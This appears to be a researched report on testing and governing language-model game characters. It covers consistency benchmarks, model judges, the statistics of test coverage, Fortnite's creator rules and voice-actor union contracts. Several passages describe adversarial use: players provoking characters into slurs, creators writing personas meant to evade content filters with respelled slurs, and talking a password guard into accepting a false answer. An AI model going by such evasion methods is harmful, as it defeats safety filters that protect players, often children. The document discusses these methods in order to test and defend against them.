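*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep a story consistent when the player is uncooperative. Its benchmark, NCP-Bench, uses the plots of 100 films, including *Iron Man*, *Alien* and *Toy Story*. The model under test narrates, describing the world and everyone in it, while another model plays one of the film's characters. A narrator has more to keep track of than Brine does, but both must remember what has happened, whatever the player says.

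Each film comes with about 17 facts that are true at the start, about 15 plot steps, and about 12 commitments. A commitment may require that something stay true, that one event come before another, or that the player reach a goal. In *Iron Man*, for example, the terrorists must capture Tony Stark before he can build his armour.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is prompted to play a difficult player who is suspicious, impatient, mischievous or acting in bad faith, and who writes one action of at most 50 words per turn. The player might accuse a character before there is any evidence, misuse an object, try to skip to a later scene or make an absurd modern request. In the paper's illustration, Stark's player opens by flying away in armour he hasn't built. The simulated player sees only what a real one would, and may not ask about prompts or hidden rules. The benchmark therefore leaves out prompt injection.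 It also doesn't score slurs or sexual content.

The narrator may block an action, but it must acknowledge what the player tried to do and explain what happened. An auditor, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks each reply for contradicted facts, broken commitments and ignored player actions. If a second check confirms a problem, the run ends. Otherwise the software updates the list of facts and play continues until the player achieves every goal or 100 turns pass.

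| Narrator | Average turns | Runs with a contradicted fact | Runs with a broken commitment | Runs with an ignored action | Plot steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% | 15.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% | 12.1% |
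| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% | 10.3% |

GPT-5.2 lasted longest, but only 42% of its runs survived 20 turns. If the risk *r* had been the same on every turn, then

(1 − r)²⁰ = 0.42, so r ≈ 0.042

or about one failure in 24 turns. Of all 600 runs, 3.5% reached 100 turns without a conflict. GPT-5.2 also completed the smallest share of the plot. A narrator can avoid contradicting itself by letting very little happen, so a studio should measure progress through the story as well as consistency.

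The most common failure was contradicting a fact. In *Alien*, the narrator had placed Dallas on the bridge, then described him standing in a doorway without explaining how he got there. In a James Bond story, the player sent a message, but the narrator wrote that he had deleted it unsent. Other narrators revealed things too early. One mentioned Buzz Lightyear before any toy in *Toy Story* had met him. The list of facts in its prompt included the fact that nobody knew about Buzz yet, so this looks like the leaks that Zhang found when a secret was in the prompt. Another narrator used Indiana Jones's famous line about snakes well before the scene it belongs to, which a licensor's staff would probably spot at once.

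Ma and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player instead of a difficult one. The average run grew from 22 turns to 46, and the share of runs with a broken commitment fell from 26% to 9%. The share with a contradicted fact fell only from 60% to 56%, but because the runs were longer, that works out to about 1.2 contradictions per 100 turns instead of 2.7.

Adding HiAgent, a memory system that summarises earlier events, reduced broken commitments from 26% of runs to 4% but increased ignored player actions from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries lose the details of what the player did. A studio that gives Brine a better memory should therefore check that he still answers the last thing the player said.

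A person can do the task. A human author narrated *Iron Man* against the difficult player and completed all 13 plot steps in 19 turns without a conflict, while most of the models failed within five turns on that story. But one author and one film are weak evidence, and none of the six models is among the latest. The auditor seems fairly reliable about the conflicts it reports, since human experts who reviewed 100 results disputed only four. It may have missed other conflicts, because when GPT-5.2 replaced it as auditor, the number of GPT-4o-mini runs that ended without a conflict fell from five to none.

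### Turning a character sheet into a checklist

A narrator could pass NCP-Bench without sounding like anyone in particular. Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *TRACE Bench* (2026) tests how well a model follows a character sheet. Software breaks 200 sheets into checklists, with 5,498 items in total, covering traits such as identity, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. A simulated user then steers an ordinary-looking conversation toward the items not yet tested. In one test, the character is Mateo Vilar, a careful accounting director at the port of Barcelona, and the user plays a cousin who wants her goods released before the tax is settled. She alters a figure to check that he notices small discrepancies. If a character violates an item once, that item stays failed even if the character behaves correctly later.

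For Brine, the user wouldn't ask whether he can read. She would hand him a map and ask which way to go.

Steering the conversation exposes far more failures than free chat. The researchers compared 95 existing conversations, in which a model had chatted freely in character for 102 messages, with guided conversations using the same model and characters. Free chat covered 74% of the 1,112 checklist items and exposed 24 failures, while guided chat covered 99.9% within 65 messages and exposed 185. An earlier benchmark's judge gave one free conversation an average score of 99.5, although it covered only five of the character's nine items. If a studio lets testers chat as they please and scores the transcripts, Brine may get high marks even though some situations never came up.

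Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best of 26 models, satisfied 95.5% of the items, excluding a separate memory test, but it still broke about one item per character. Consistency with the character makes up only 45% of the overall ranking score, which also includes language quality, variety and reply length. A licensor would want to see the consistency score separately.

### Simulated players are too polite

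Both benchmarks use a model to play the user, and such models tend to be more cooperative and polite than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out customer service tasks with an AI agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users cooperated too readily and gave all their information at the start. They also adapted to the agent's mistakes without complaint, whereas people objected. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of simulated users' turns but only 19.9% of real users'.

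Telling a simulated player to be difficult should help, but it may not be difficult in the way real players are. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) found that people push back more after an assistant challenges something they said. The study's main GPT simulator changed much less and tended to repeat its request, although three other simulators came closer to real users. None of this research involved games. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their difficult player uses only one strategy and that real users may attack differently. A studio could pay people to try to break Brine, then check whether its simulated players try the same things.

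### A second model as judge

People can't read every test conversation, so researchers usually have a second model judge the conversations. The judge receives the character sheet, the conversation and a scoring guide. Following the guide, it might check whether Brine did anything his sheet rules out, and quote the line if he did. A person can check that answer much more easily than a score of seven out of ten for sounding like Brine.

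Some judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. TRACE Bench's simulated user, which also keeps the checklist, matched the majority of seven human raters on 558 of 600 items. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the human majority 90% to 100% of the time when comparing two portrayals on particular qualities. But in *CPO* (2025), the best judge chose the right portrayal only 73.9% of the time even when all five human raters agreed, and judges did worse as the raters disagreed more.

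Some agreement is also luck. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured their judge's agreement with a person using kappa, which corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their judge had a κ of 0.65 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A studio needs to correct for chance because bad replies are rare. Suppose people find five bad replies in 100 and a useless judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with them 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is zero.

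Judges also have known biases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) summarises research in which judges favoured longer answers, changed their verdict with the order of the replies, scored leniently and often missed errors that researchers had inserted. A studio can test whether its judge misses errors by inserting a few lines in which Brine reads a signpost and counting how many the judge catches.

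A more basic problem is that a judge may lose track of who is talking. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a short exchange and asked which of several characters had spoken the second line. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, and people averaged 90.8% on a sample of hard cases. In one example, Harry Potter privately wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. The model wrongly chose Hermione because the reply sounded measured. The researchers deliberately kept questions that an AI model found difficult, and the models date from 2025, so current judges probably do better on ordinary dialogue. Still, the mistake suggests that a judge may go by a character's usual style and overlook what is happening in the scene.

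Whether a character reaches a pass mark depends on the judge. In *MemRole* (2026), three judges scored the same role-play by Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.5, 72.0 and 79.4 out of 100. If a contract required a score of 75, that role-play would pass with one judge and fail with the other two. The judges agreed much more closely on how the models ranked, so a studio can more safely use a judge to compare two versions of Brine than to certify that one meets a pass mark.

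Judging the voice is harder. In *Speech-DRAME*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score acted speech. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with human ratings on mostly synthetic speech, but −0.14 on recordings of human actors, so it was no use for separating good acting from bad in those recordings. Such a model might help a studio choose between two synthetic readings of a line, but a performer's family couldn't rely on it to judge whether the replica does justice to the performance.

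### Scoring a licensor's taste

A rule like "Brine never swears" is easy to score, but a licensor may reject a line because "that isn't our Brine", which is not easy to score. The licensor might love "I have sunk better ships by sneezing" in general but reject it when Brine says it about a ship that is also a ride in the company's theme park. A rule against mocking the company's property would stop that line, but it would also stop Brine from mocking his own ship, which he does in every film. TRACE Bench acknowledges that charm, pacing and aesthetic fit are hard to reduce to a checklist, and that a character can satisfy most of the items on one and still be flat.

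Examples are probably a better starting point than rules. The licensor's staff could mark several hundred test replies as acceptable or not, and the studio could give some of them to the judge as examples and keep the rest to test it. Two members of staff should mark the same replies separately. If they agree on only 80%, a judge that agrees with one of them 80% of the time is doing as well as anyone could expect. The writers can also use the disagreements to find where the character sheet is vague. The marks will go out of date, though, when a new film changes the character or someone else takes over approvals.

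### What ten thousand clean tests show

Suppose Brine gives 10,000 test replies and every one is acceptable. If his true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

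For 10,000 tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. In a game with 50 million replies a day, that rate would produce

50,000,000 × 0.0003 = 15,000 bad replies a day

The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 15,000 bad replies a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the studio would need 150 million tests without a bad reply, which is as many replies as the game produces in three days.

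The limit of 15,000 is optimistic. If the judge catches only half of the bad replies, the limit doubles to 30,000. Replies in the same conversation also aren't independent, because a character who has slipped once is likely to slip again. If the 10,000 replies came from 200 conversations of 50 replies each, the safest reading is that up to 3/200, or 1.5%, of conversations might contain a failure.

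The calculation also assumes that players will say the same sorts of things as the testers did. Live players adapt to what the character says, and they share what works. Suppose a certain question gets a slur out of Brine half the time, but only one tester's message in a million resembles it. In 10,000 tests, there is about a 99% chance that nobody asks it. Then somebody posts a clip, and one message in 1,000 becomes that question:

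50,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 25,000 bad replies a day

A character that hasn't changed can still do worse when the questions change. TRACE Bench tested a similar effect by collecting the lines of questioning that had exposed failures and having its simulated user build on them, with the same characters and checklists. All 26 models did worse, and the average share of checklist items they satisfied fell from 85.0% to 76.5%. GPT-5.5 lost 3.6 points, while one small role-play model lost almost 19.

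Before release, a studio can save every trick that makes the character break role, create variations of it, and rerun the whole collection whenever it changes the prompt, a filter or the model. The collection won't include tricks that nobody has found yet, so the studio can also release the character to a small group first, while a bad reply reaches few people and the character is easy to withdraw.

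## Platform rules on who may change or provoke a character

On 16 April 2026, Epic Games began letting people who build their own Fortnite games, which it calls islands, write and test talking characters using a feature called conversations. They could not publish these characters until version 41.30 came out on 30 July, according to Epic's *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes*. Because Epic no longer writes every talking character in Fortnite, it needs rules for the people who write them as well as for the people who talk to them.

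### What a creator can set

A creator names the character, writes its personality and knowledge, chooses its voice and decides how it reacts when a player talks over it. Epic Games also lets creators connect a character's replies to events on the island. The creator registers an action by describing when it applies, for example "whenever the player has asked you for the time", and stating whether the model must address it in every reply. The model uses the description to determine whether the player has met the condition, and fills in a small form. The creator's code then runs using the contents of the form.

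Epic suggests using this to put part of a game behind a password or a riddle. The model has to interpret the description, so a player can try to convince the character that the right answer has already come up. A creator can prevent this by having the model pass the player's exact answer to ordinary code, which compares it with the password. A guard who must find the player "worthy" is harder to protect, because only the model can judge that.

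Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) tell creators that "your island is your responsibility", but creators see very little of what their characters say. Version 41.30 gave them statistics on the share of players who talked to a character and the average number of interactions among those who did. A character that insults every tenth player could look popular by both measures. Epic keeps a transcript only when a player reports a reply, and the transcript goes to Epic.

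### Rule 1.22 and its penalties

Epic added Rule 1.22 to its developer rules on the day it launched the tool, and Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) lists no later change to it. The rule requires a persona to suit the island's age rating and forbids creators to:

- create a persona designed to give medical or mental health guidance
- create a persona that plays a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion
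- try to get around Epic's safety systems, for instance by designing a persona to bypass the content restrictions

The ban on medical personas depends on the creator's purpose. If Captain Brine, a ghost pirate, tells a player to live on water for a week, his creator probably hasn't broken the rule, because the character wasn't designed to give health advice. The rule keeps out imitation doctors and therapists, whose advice players would be more likely to follow, and relies on filters to catch stray advice from other characters.

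Epic's ban on romantic personas doesn't include the word "designed", so a strict reading could cover a shopkeeper whom a player has talked into a love affair, as players did with characters in Where Winds Meet. Epic would probably be reluctant to punish a creator for that. Epic still allows romance as a theme within limits, so Brine can mourn a lost wife. But a companion like Ryza in her befriending mode would be hard to publish under this rule.

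The ban on getting around the safety systems deals with hostile creators, who are in a much stronger position than hostile players because they write part of the instructions that the model gives priority over the player's words. A player has to trick Brine into using a slur, but a creator could tell him to use respelled slurs that a text filter won't recognise. Epic's filters still apply to whatever the creator writes, but the persona prompt would be written to evade them.

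Epic's general rules for islands also restrict what a character may say. They allow infrequent mild profanity but no references to alcohol "in any form", so Brine can't ask for rum. Epic also tells creators that it would be misleading to say they are recording or storing a player's voice. A detective character who says he is recording an interview could therefore get his creator in trouble, even though most players would recognise the line as part of the story.

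Epic handles breaches case by case. It may warn the creator, make the island harder to find, disable content or withdraw the right to publish. For severe or repeated breaches, it may permanently ban the account or stop it from earning money.

### Characters that creators can't rewrite

In July, Epic supplied ready-made voices and personalities for 36 Fortnite characters, so creators don't have to invent their own. The voices come from independent actors who agreed to this use, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026).

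Epic locked 17 of the 36 characters from version 41.30, including Agent Jonesy and the walking banana Peely. Creators can publish islands with these characters but can't edit their voices or personalities. Without the lock, a creator could make Peely express bigoted views in the character's own voice. Creators can still edit the other 19, subject to Epic's rules.

The lock stops creators from changing a character's persona, but players can still say anything to the character. It may also help players share tricks, because if Peely has the same persona on every island, a question that makes him misbehave on one will probably work on the others. But Epic can then correct the persona once for all of them.

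Central control can prevent creators from fixing a character owner's mistakes. In version 41.30, the locked character Red Ruin Joni introduced herself as "Helsie Midnight" because of an error by her owner, not an attack. Epic Games acknowledged in a forum post that her persona contained the wrong name and that creators couldn't correct it. Without the lock, any creator could have done so in a minute. Epic planned a fix for 20 August, three weeks after the release.

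An update can also change how creators' own characters behave. A bug report on Epic's forum, *FN 40.30 completely broke instructions in Personality*, describes an NPC that followed its instructions before that update but ignored them afterward, including one never to mention the player's name or outfit. Epic marked the fault as fixed. Even creators who test a character thoroughly before publishing may have to test it again after an update they didn't ask for.

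### Characters that belong to other companies

Epic Games stated in August 2026 that conversations were "currently not supported for any brand islands", which are islands built with material that Epic offers from particular brands. Epic's *Game Collections in Fortnite* lists LEGO, Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, The Walking Dead, Squid Game and KPop Demon Hunters, along with Fall Guys and Rocket Racing. Epic does not say in its overview of conversations whether or when the exclusion will end. As far as Epic's documentation shows, creators therefore cannot publish a talking Ninja Turtle, although they can now publish Peely as a talking character.

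Star Wars isn't in that list of brands, but Star Wars islands come under the same partner licensing agreement as LEGO islands, so the exclusion presumably covers them too. Epic Games' *STAR WARS Brand Rules* allow creators to combine walls and rocks into new buildings, but require them to use characters, vehicles and weapons "exactly as provided without distortion". Creators may not make a new version of a character or import one from elsewhere.

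The brand rules also forbid creators to use a character to endorse a product or a political or religious cause. They bar obscene, violent or discriminatory uses, and creators may not mix Star Wars with other companies' films, games or books. Disney can report an island to Epic. If Epic finds a breach, it removes the content, and the creator loses the island's engagement payments. A creator who repeatedly breaks the rules can lose access to the Star Wars material or the whole account. Disney takes 20% of a Star Wars island's engagement payments and 30% of its income from sales to players, so it has a financial reason to keep good islands open.

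These rules suit objects that stay the same after a creator places them. An inspector can look at a stormtrooper and see whether somebody has recoloured him. If the stormtrooper could talk, a player might ask him which soft drink he prefers or whom he would vote for, and a direct answer could amount to endorsing a brand or a party, even though the creator had changed nothing. Fortnite's own Vader had this problem when a player asked him about skibidi toilets. His answer brought another company's creation into a Star Wars conversation, which the rules would forbid a creator to do deliberately.

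The phrase "exactly as provided" would also need to be redefined for speech. The nearest equivalent is a locked persona, because the owner can at least approve its personality and voice. Red Ruin Joni's wrong name suggests that the owner would also need to test the locked version carefully.

### Closing a feature and making it safe

Epic has previously withheld features to protect a brand. Epic Games' *Working with LEGO Islands in Fortnite Creative* explains that LEGO islands lack an option to drop LEGO objects because creators could use some of its features to break the brand's rules. Epic may have excluded brand islands from conversations for a similar reason, although its August guide doesn't give one. The decision could also have been due to licences that don't cover generated speech, or to a shortage of staff to review characters.

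An exclusion is very effective against the failure it targets. If the tool doesn't support Ninja Turtles, no player can make a creator's Ninja Turtle swear through conversations. But the exclusion doesn't change how easily the model can be provoked, so it isn't evidence of how the turtle would behave if Epic allowed him. To call the character safe, Epic would need to show that he rarely fails when hostile players talk to him, which takes the kind of testing a studio would do for Brine.

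The exclusion also depends on the software recognising a brand island. On an ordinary island, a creator could write an original-looking persona for a towering villain with laboured breathing and describe a deep, menacing voice for him. Epic's intellectual property rules forbid a copy of Vader, but somebody would have to notice the resemblance. A licensor that relied only on the exclusion could miss such imitations.

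Besides Vader, Epic put two AI-voiced characters into LEGO Fortnite Brick Life for a limited time, according to Brick Fanatics' *LEGO Fortnite introduces AI-voiced characters in Brick Life*. The same article quotes a LEGO Group statement about some AI-generated quiz pictures, which said the company's policy was not to use generative AI to create LEGO content. A brand owner may accept AI speech in a mode that Epic runs and still not want thousands of strangers to write it. Age limits give LEGO another reason for caution, because Epic Games' *Create Your Own LEGO Islands with Fortnite Creative and UEFN* requires LEGO islands to be rated PEGI 7 or lower in most of Europe.

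### What Epic gains by hosting the model

Conversations launched on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Epic Games' overview of the feature describes models that Epic hosts itself. The overview doesn't name the models or explain the change, so readers can only infer the advantages of hosting them.

The clearest advantage would be control over when the model changes. A company that rents a model may have to move to a new version when the supplier retires the old one. If Epic has its own copy, it can keep the version it tested until its testers are ready to replace it. A licensor could then approve a character on a named version and ask Epic not to change the model without another review.

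Epic could also train the model on its characters' dialogue, perhaps with a separate adapter for each of the 17 locked characters. It could monitor or steer the model's internal activations, which suppliers of rented models rarely allow. Epic's documentation doesn't show that it does either. Hosting the model also means players' speech no longer has to go to Google, which may reassure parents.

Epic takes on more work in return. Google had trained Gemini to refuse harmful requests and could fix faults in it. Epic now has to make sure that its replacement model refuses at least as reliably, and creators have to retest any characters they built on Gemini. Epic has not published a comparison of how often the two models fail, so the switch is not yet evidence that its characters are harder to provoke.

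### Reports and parental permission

A player who hears a bad reply can report it by opening a menu, choosing "Conversational AI" and accepting. Epic Games says in *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?* that its teams review these reports and that the process is separate from reporting another player's voice chat.

A report sends Epic only a text log, so reviewers may miss failures that depend on sound, such as prank names that are obscene only when spoken. A useful report form would let the player say what was wrong with the reply.

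The player who reports a character's reply may not be the one who provoked it. Epic Games' *v41.20 Known Issues and Pre-Release Updates* described a fault that prevented players muted in voice chat from hearing other people's questions to a character or the answers, so other players evidently hear these exchanges in normal use. A reply that one player provokes as a prank may therefore reach a child who never spoke to the character, and that child's complaint may be Epic's only record of the exchange.

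Parents can prevent some of this with a setting, described in Epic Games' *Parental Controls*, for whether a child may use voice or text with AI features in Epic's products. Epic gives children a restricted Cabined Account until a parent consents. A child with this account can't talk to AI characters until a parent finishes setting up the account and gives permission. Epic Games' *Parental Consent for Epic Accounts* shows that Cabined Accounts also lack voice chat with other players and real-money purchases.

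The AI setting is so broad that a parent who wants a child to talk to Peely, whose personality Epic wrote, apparently has to allow personas written by strangers as well. Parents can get a weekly report of the child's playing time, but it doesn't include what a character said. A separate permission for locked characters would let parents allow only the personas that Epic controls.

### Whether to punish players

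Rule 1.22 applies to people who build islands. Players must follow Epic's terms of service and Community Rules. When a player breaks them, Epic considers how severe the offence is and whether the player has offended before. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of social features such as voice chat to a permanent ban. A permanently banned player can lose every game and item bought on the account, and Epic may act against the player's other accounts. Epic Games' *Why is my Fortnite account banned?* says banned players receive an e-mail naming the rule they broke and can appeal.

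Epic does punish speech on a large scale when the target is another person. In September 2025, it said it had banned thousands of players in one weekend for what they said in voice chat, after it introduced a mode that let strangers hear one another. According to GamesRadar's *Epic Games banned thousands of Fortnite players over the last weekend* (2025), players had complained of sexist comments and slurs, and Epic asked them to send reports because the reports gave it evidence.

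Deterrence is harder when the target is a character. Friends laughing at a prank seldom report it, so Epic usually has no transcript. The easiest people to identify are those who post clips under their own names, but punishing them would also attract the most attention. A story about a streamer banned for swearing at Darth Vader would spread the original clip further.

Punishment also risks catching people who did nothing serious. Suppose one in 1,000 of Vader's 10 million players had sworn at him or tried to trick him. Epic would have had 10,000 cases to judge. If it got 5% of them wrong by punishing players who didn't deserve it, that would be 500 people, many of them perhaps children. A player who asks about regional slang out of curiosity may use exactly the same words as one who is trying to get the character to say a slur.

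Harsh penalties could also make weaknesses harder to find. A player who discovers that a certain question makes Brine break character might report it to the studio, post it, or share it privately with friends. If reporting it could lead to a ban, sharing it privately looks safer, and the studio learns of the trick later. SpiralAI's warning to Ryza's users has the same drawback.

The case for punishment is stronger when someone uses a character to hurt another person, such as by making it repeat racial abuse at a squadmate, or extracts a performer's voice from the game. For ordinary provocation, a studio could make the character stop talking to that player for the rest of the match. This takes away the fun of the prank, and a player penalized by mistake loses only a few minutes of conversation. Epic Games has said it may limit how much players use conversations. Its stated reason is capacity,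 but a limit would also slow down anyone who tries hundreds of questions to find one that works.

### Rules from outside the game

Since January 2024, Valve has required developers who sell games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, to disclose AI-generated content, including dialogue, whether it is made before release or generated while the game runs. If content is generated while the game runs, the developer must also describe the guardrails that stop the game from producing anything illegal. Valve shows much of the disclosure on the game's store page and lets players report illegal content from inside the game. In January 2026, Valve clarified that developers don't need to disclose AI tools that only make development more efficient.

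Valve's question about guardrails covers only illegal content. A slur from Vader or a joke about Brine's third film would be legal in most places, so a developer could answer truthfully and still release a character that upsets its licensor. The disclosure does at least tell buyers that AI generates some of the dialogue. Steam's rule doesn't apply to Fortnite, which Epic distributes itself.

Age ratings are hard to apply to generated characters because they normally describe content that somebody can examine. Epic requires creators to obtain a rating through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which assigns ratings based on a developer's answers to a questionnaire. Creators must answer accurately about what their island contains, but for a generated character they can describe only the persona they wrote and the replies they saw in testing. Even if a creator answers honestly, a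 player may later get the character to say a sexual expletive, which Epic's rules forbid on every island.

California has gone further with Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the companion is an AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

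The law exempts a video game character only if its replies stay on the subject of the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other unrelated topics. Many scripted characters easily meet these conditions, but a character run by a language model may not, because no prompt can guarantee that it will avoid a subject. Vader discussed pornography on his first morning, so he would have had difficulty qualifying for the exemption.

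A character outside the exemption falls under the law only if it also fits the definition of a companion. Epic clears a conversation after each round, which makes it harder for its characters to sustain a relationship. An app like RyzaChat, which invites people to befriend one character over weeks, would fit the definition much better if it operated in California.

The exemption can also conflict with good safety design. Epic's characters direct players who express thoughts of self-harm to professional help, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as discussing self-harm. A developer who made Brine ignore the subject might have a better claim to the exemption, but a child in danger would get a joke instead of help. The safer choice is to give Brine the crisis response and, if he could count as a companion, to follow the law's other requirements as well.

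## Contracts for voices, likenesses and characters

Epic Games can set rules for island builders because it runs Fortnite. But it doesn't own Darth Vader or James Earl Jones's voice, so it needed permission from others before Vader could speak in the game. A studio may need three separate permissions for one talking character.

The film company that owns Captain Brine can let a game studio use his name, appearance and story. The actor who plays him in the films controls the use of his own voice, unless he has signed that control away. If the studio has a contract with a performers' union, it may also have to bargain with the union before it uses software to do work that the contract covers.

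None of these parties can give permission for the others. For example, Kristen Bell's deal with Meta for her voice gave Meta no right to Disney's Princess Anna. Brine's owner can license a replica of the actor's voice only if the actor has given the owner that right. An actor who sells his voice can't waive the union's right to bargain for colleagues who would otherwise have got the work.

### The permissions behind Darth Vader

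The contracts between Epic, Disney and Jones or his family are not public. Public statements show that Disney and the family approved of the talking Vader, but not which subjects the parties ruled out, who could order Epic to switch him off, or who would pay if he caused a loss.

Permission for the character is the simplest part, because Disney owns Vader through Lucasfilm and promoted the feature jointly with Epic. Permission for the voice is more complicated. In 2022, the Ukrainian company Respeecher used recordings of Jones's earlier performances to recreate Vader's voice for the Disney+ series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*. Parreno (2025) writes in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Vs. Epic Games* that Jones approved of recreating his voice with AI. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, mentions reports that he signed over the rights to his voice before he died.

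Agreeing to let a synthetic voice answer strangers is a bigger step than agreeing to its use in a television series. Writers wrote Vader's lines for *Obi-Wan Kenobi*, and the producers could discard any reading they disliked, whereas Fortnite players heard lines that nobody had heard before them. Jones may have signed something broad enough to cover both uses. But if he signed it when the series was made, ChatGPT had not been released, and most people didn't yet know what an open-ended conversation with a language model was like. The supplier had also changed, from Respeecher to ElevenLabs, and a performer's agreement with one company doesn't automatically let another build a copy.

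The family's role is unclear too. Disney described a "close consultation" with them, which could mean they signed a licence or only that Disney asked their opinion. If Jones had already transferred the rights, Disney may not have needed the family's signature. Consulting them was still sensible, because relatives who denounced the character would have embarrassed everyone involved.

On 19 May 2025, three days after Vader's launch, the union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles disputes between unions and private employers. *Charge Against Employer* (2025) names Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract for Fortnite. It alleges that Llama failed to bargain in good faith by using AI-generated voices "to replace bargaining unit work" (work covered by the union's contract) without giving the union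 notice or a chance to bargain.

SAG-AFTRA said publicly that it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. But other actors had matched Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone" in video games, and the union wanted to bargain over the technology that replaced them. On this view, Jones's consent was not enough, because the people losing work were the actors who imitated him.

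Proskauer said the dispute was about process rather than the technology itself. The firm pointed to management-rights clauses, which list decisions an employer may make alone. A clause that clearly let Llama adopt new technology might have defeated the charge, though a vague one would have left room for argument. Proskauer thought the case could set a major precedent.

Nobody has ruled on whether Epic broke the law. The docket in NLRB's *Llama Productions LLC* (2025) shows that the agency approved a request to withdraw the charge on 16 July 2025 and closed the case without giving a reason. A week earlier, union members had approved a new contract with the game companies, which covers Llama, according to TRT World. The union probably dropped the charge as part of that wider settlement.

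### What the union agreement requires

The new contract, the 2025 Interactive Media Agreement, came two months after Vader's launch but has terms for characters like him. It runs until 31 October 2028, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, and also covers Disney Character Voices.

The agreement distinguishes two kinds of replica by source. A *digital replica* comes mainly from performances that the union's game contracts cover. An *independently created digital replica* comes from other material, such as a podcast interview, or from typing the performer's name into an AI tool. *Real-time generation* means using a replica to voice new dialogue while the game runs, as was done with Vader. The employers' *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), which SAG-AFTRA published, applied that term only to replicas made from covered game work. The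 final agreement applies it to both kinds, according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025).

Consent has to be in writing, clear and conspicuous, and separately signed or initialled. It must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use and state whether the replica will speak in real time. When hiring a performer, a studio usually can't ask for consent to replicas in future games, though it may do so for a named franchise. Consent continues after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the performer has already died, the studio must ask the estate or another authorised representative. If nobody can find one, the union decides.

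The description must also tell the performer whether the work involves profanity, sexual or violent content, or slurs. That question suits a script, but players might get a slur out of Brine, a family-film pirate, even if the studio had answered no in good faith. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) reports the union's summary of the agreement, which says that consent becomes invalid if the use no longer matches the description. Brine's actor could argue that the slur took the replica outside his consent. The studio would answer that it never asked for a slur and had tried to prevent one. The studio probably has the better argument after a single clip, but a much weaker one if it knows that players can repeatedly get slurs out of Brine and leaves him running.

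Performers can normally suspend their consent during a strike. Slator reports an exception for a replica that a studio has already built into a game for real-time generation. So if Brine's actor went on strike, the game could keep generating new lines for Brine in the actor's voice.

The bargaining papers help explain this. SAG-AFTRA told members in its *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025) that consent to real-time generation would last "in perpetuity". It also said it had made concessions on pay for this use because employers might find the function too difficult and costly to turn off. That reason is not very persuasive for a game that updates over the internet. Epic ran Vader for a limited time, so it evidently could turn him off. The cost is more likely commercial, since a studio that has sold a game with a talking character doesn't want to silence that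 character during a labour dispute.

After release, the studio has 90 days to report which characters used the replica and how it calculated the pay. SAG-AFTRA had argued that the report should describe what those characters did, because a performer learns little from their names alone. The employers' proposal of 9 May covered only the characters and the payment. A single report soon after launch also can't cover what a character says in the years that follow.

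Under both sides' drafts from May 2025, disputes go to an arbitrator who may award only money. If the final text kept that wording, the arbitrator can't order an actor's replica shut down, so an actor who wants that remedy needs a separate shutdown right in his own contract.

### Replicas the agreement may miss

A performer who licenses his voice outside the games industry may lose some of this protection. According to Davis+Gilbert, a studio needs no further consent for an independently created replica if it comes from a third party the performer has authorised, such as an AI licensing platform. SAG-AFTRA warned members about this exception during the talks. Brine's actor might approve a replica for audiobooks and later hear it in a game, if he gave the platform broad enough rights to supply it.

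If Jones had authorised Lucasfilm to supply his voice to others, an exception in the new terms might have let Epic use it without asking his family. According to Davis+Gilbert, real-time speech would still require a minimum payment with either kind of replica.

The definition of an independently created replica is also limited to performers who worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the previous three years, so a replica of a star who died decades ago, built from old films, would seem to fall outside it. In the May drafts, both sides accepted that the agreement would not cover every replica, and employers promised to follow the applicable law for the rest.

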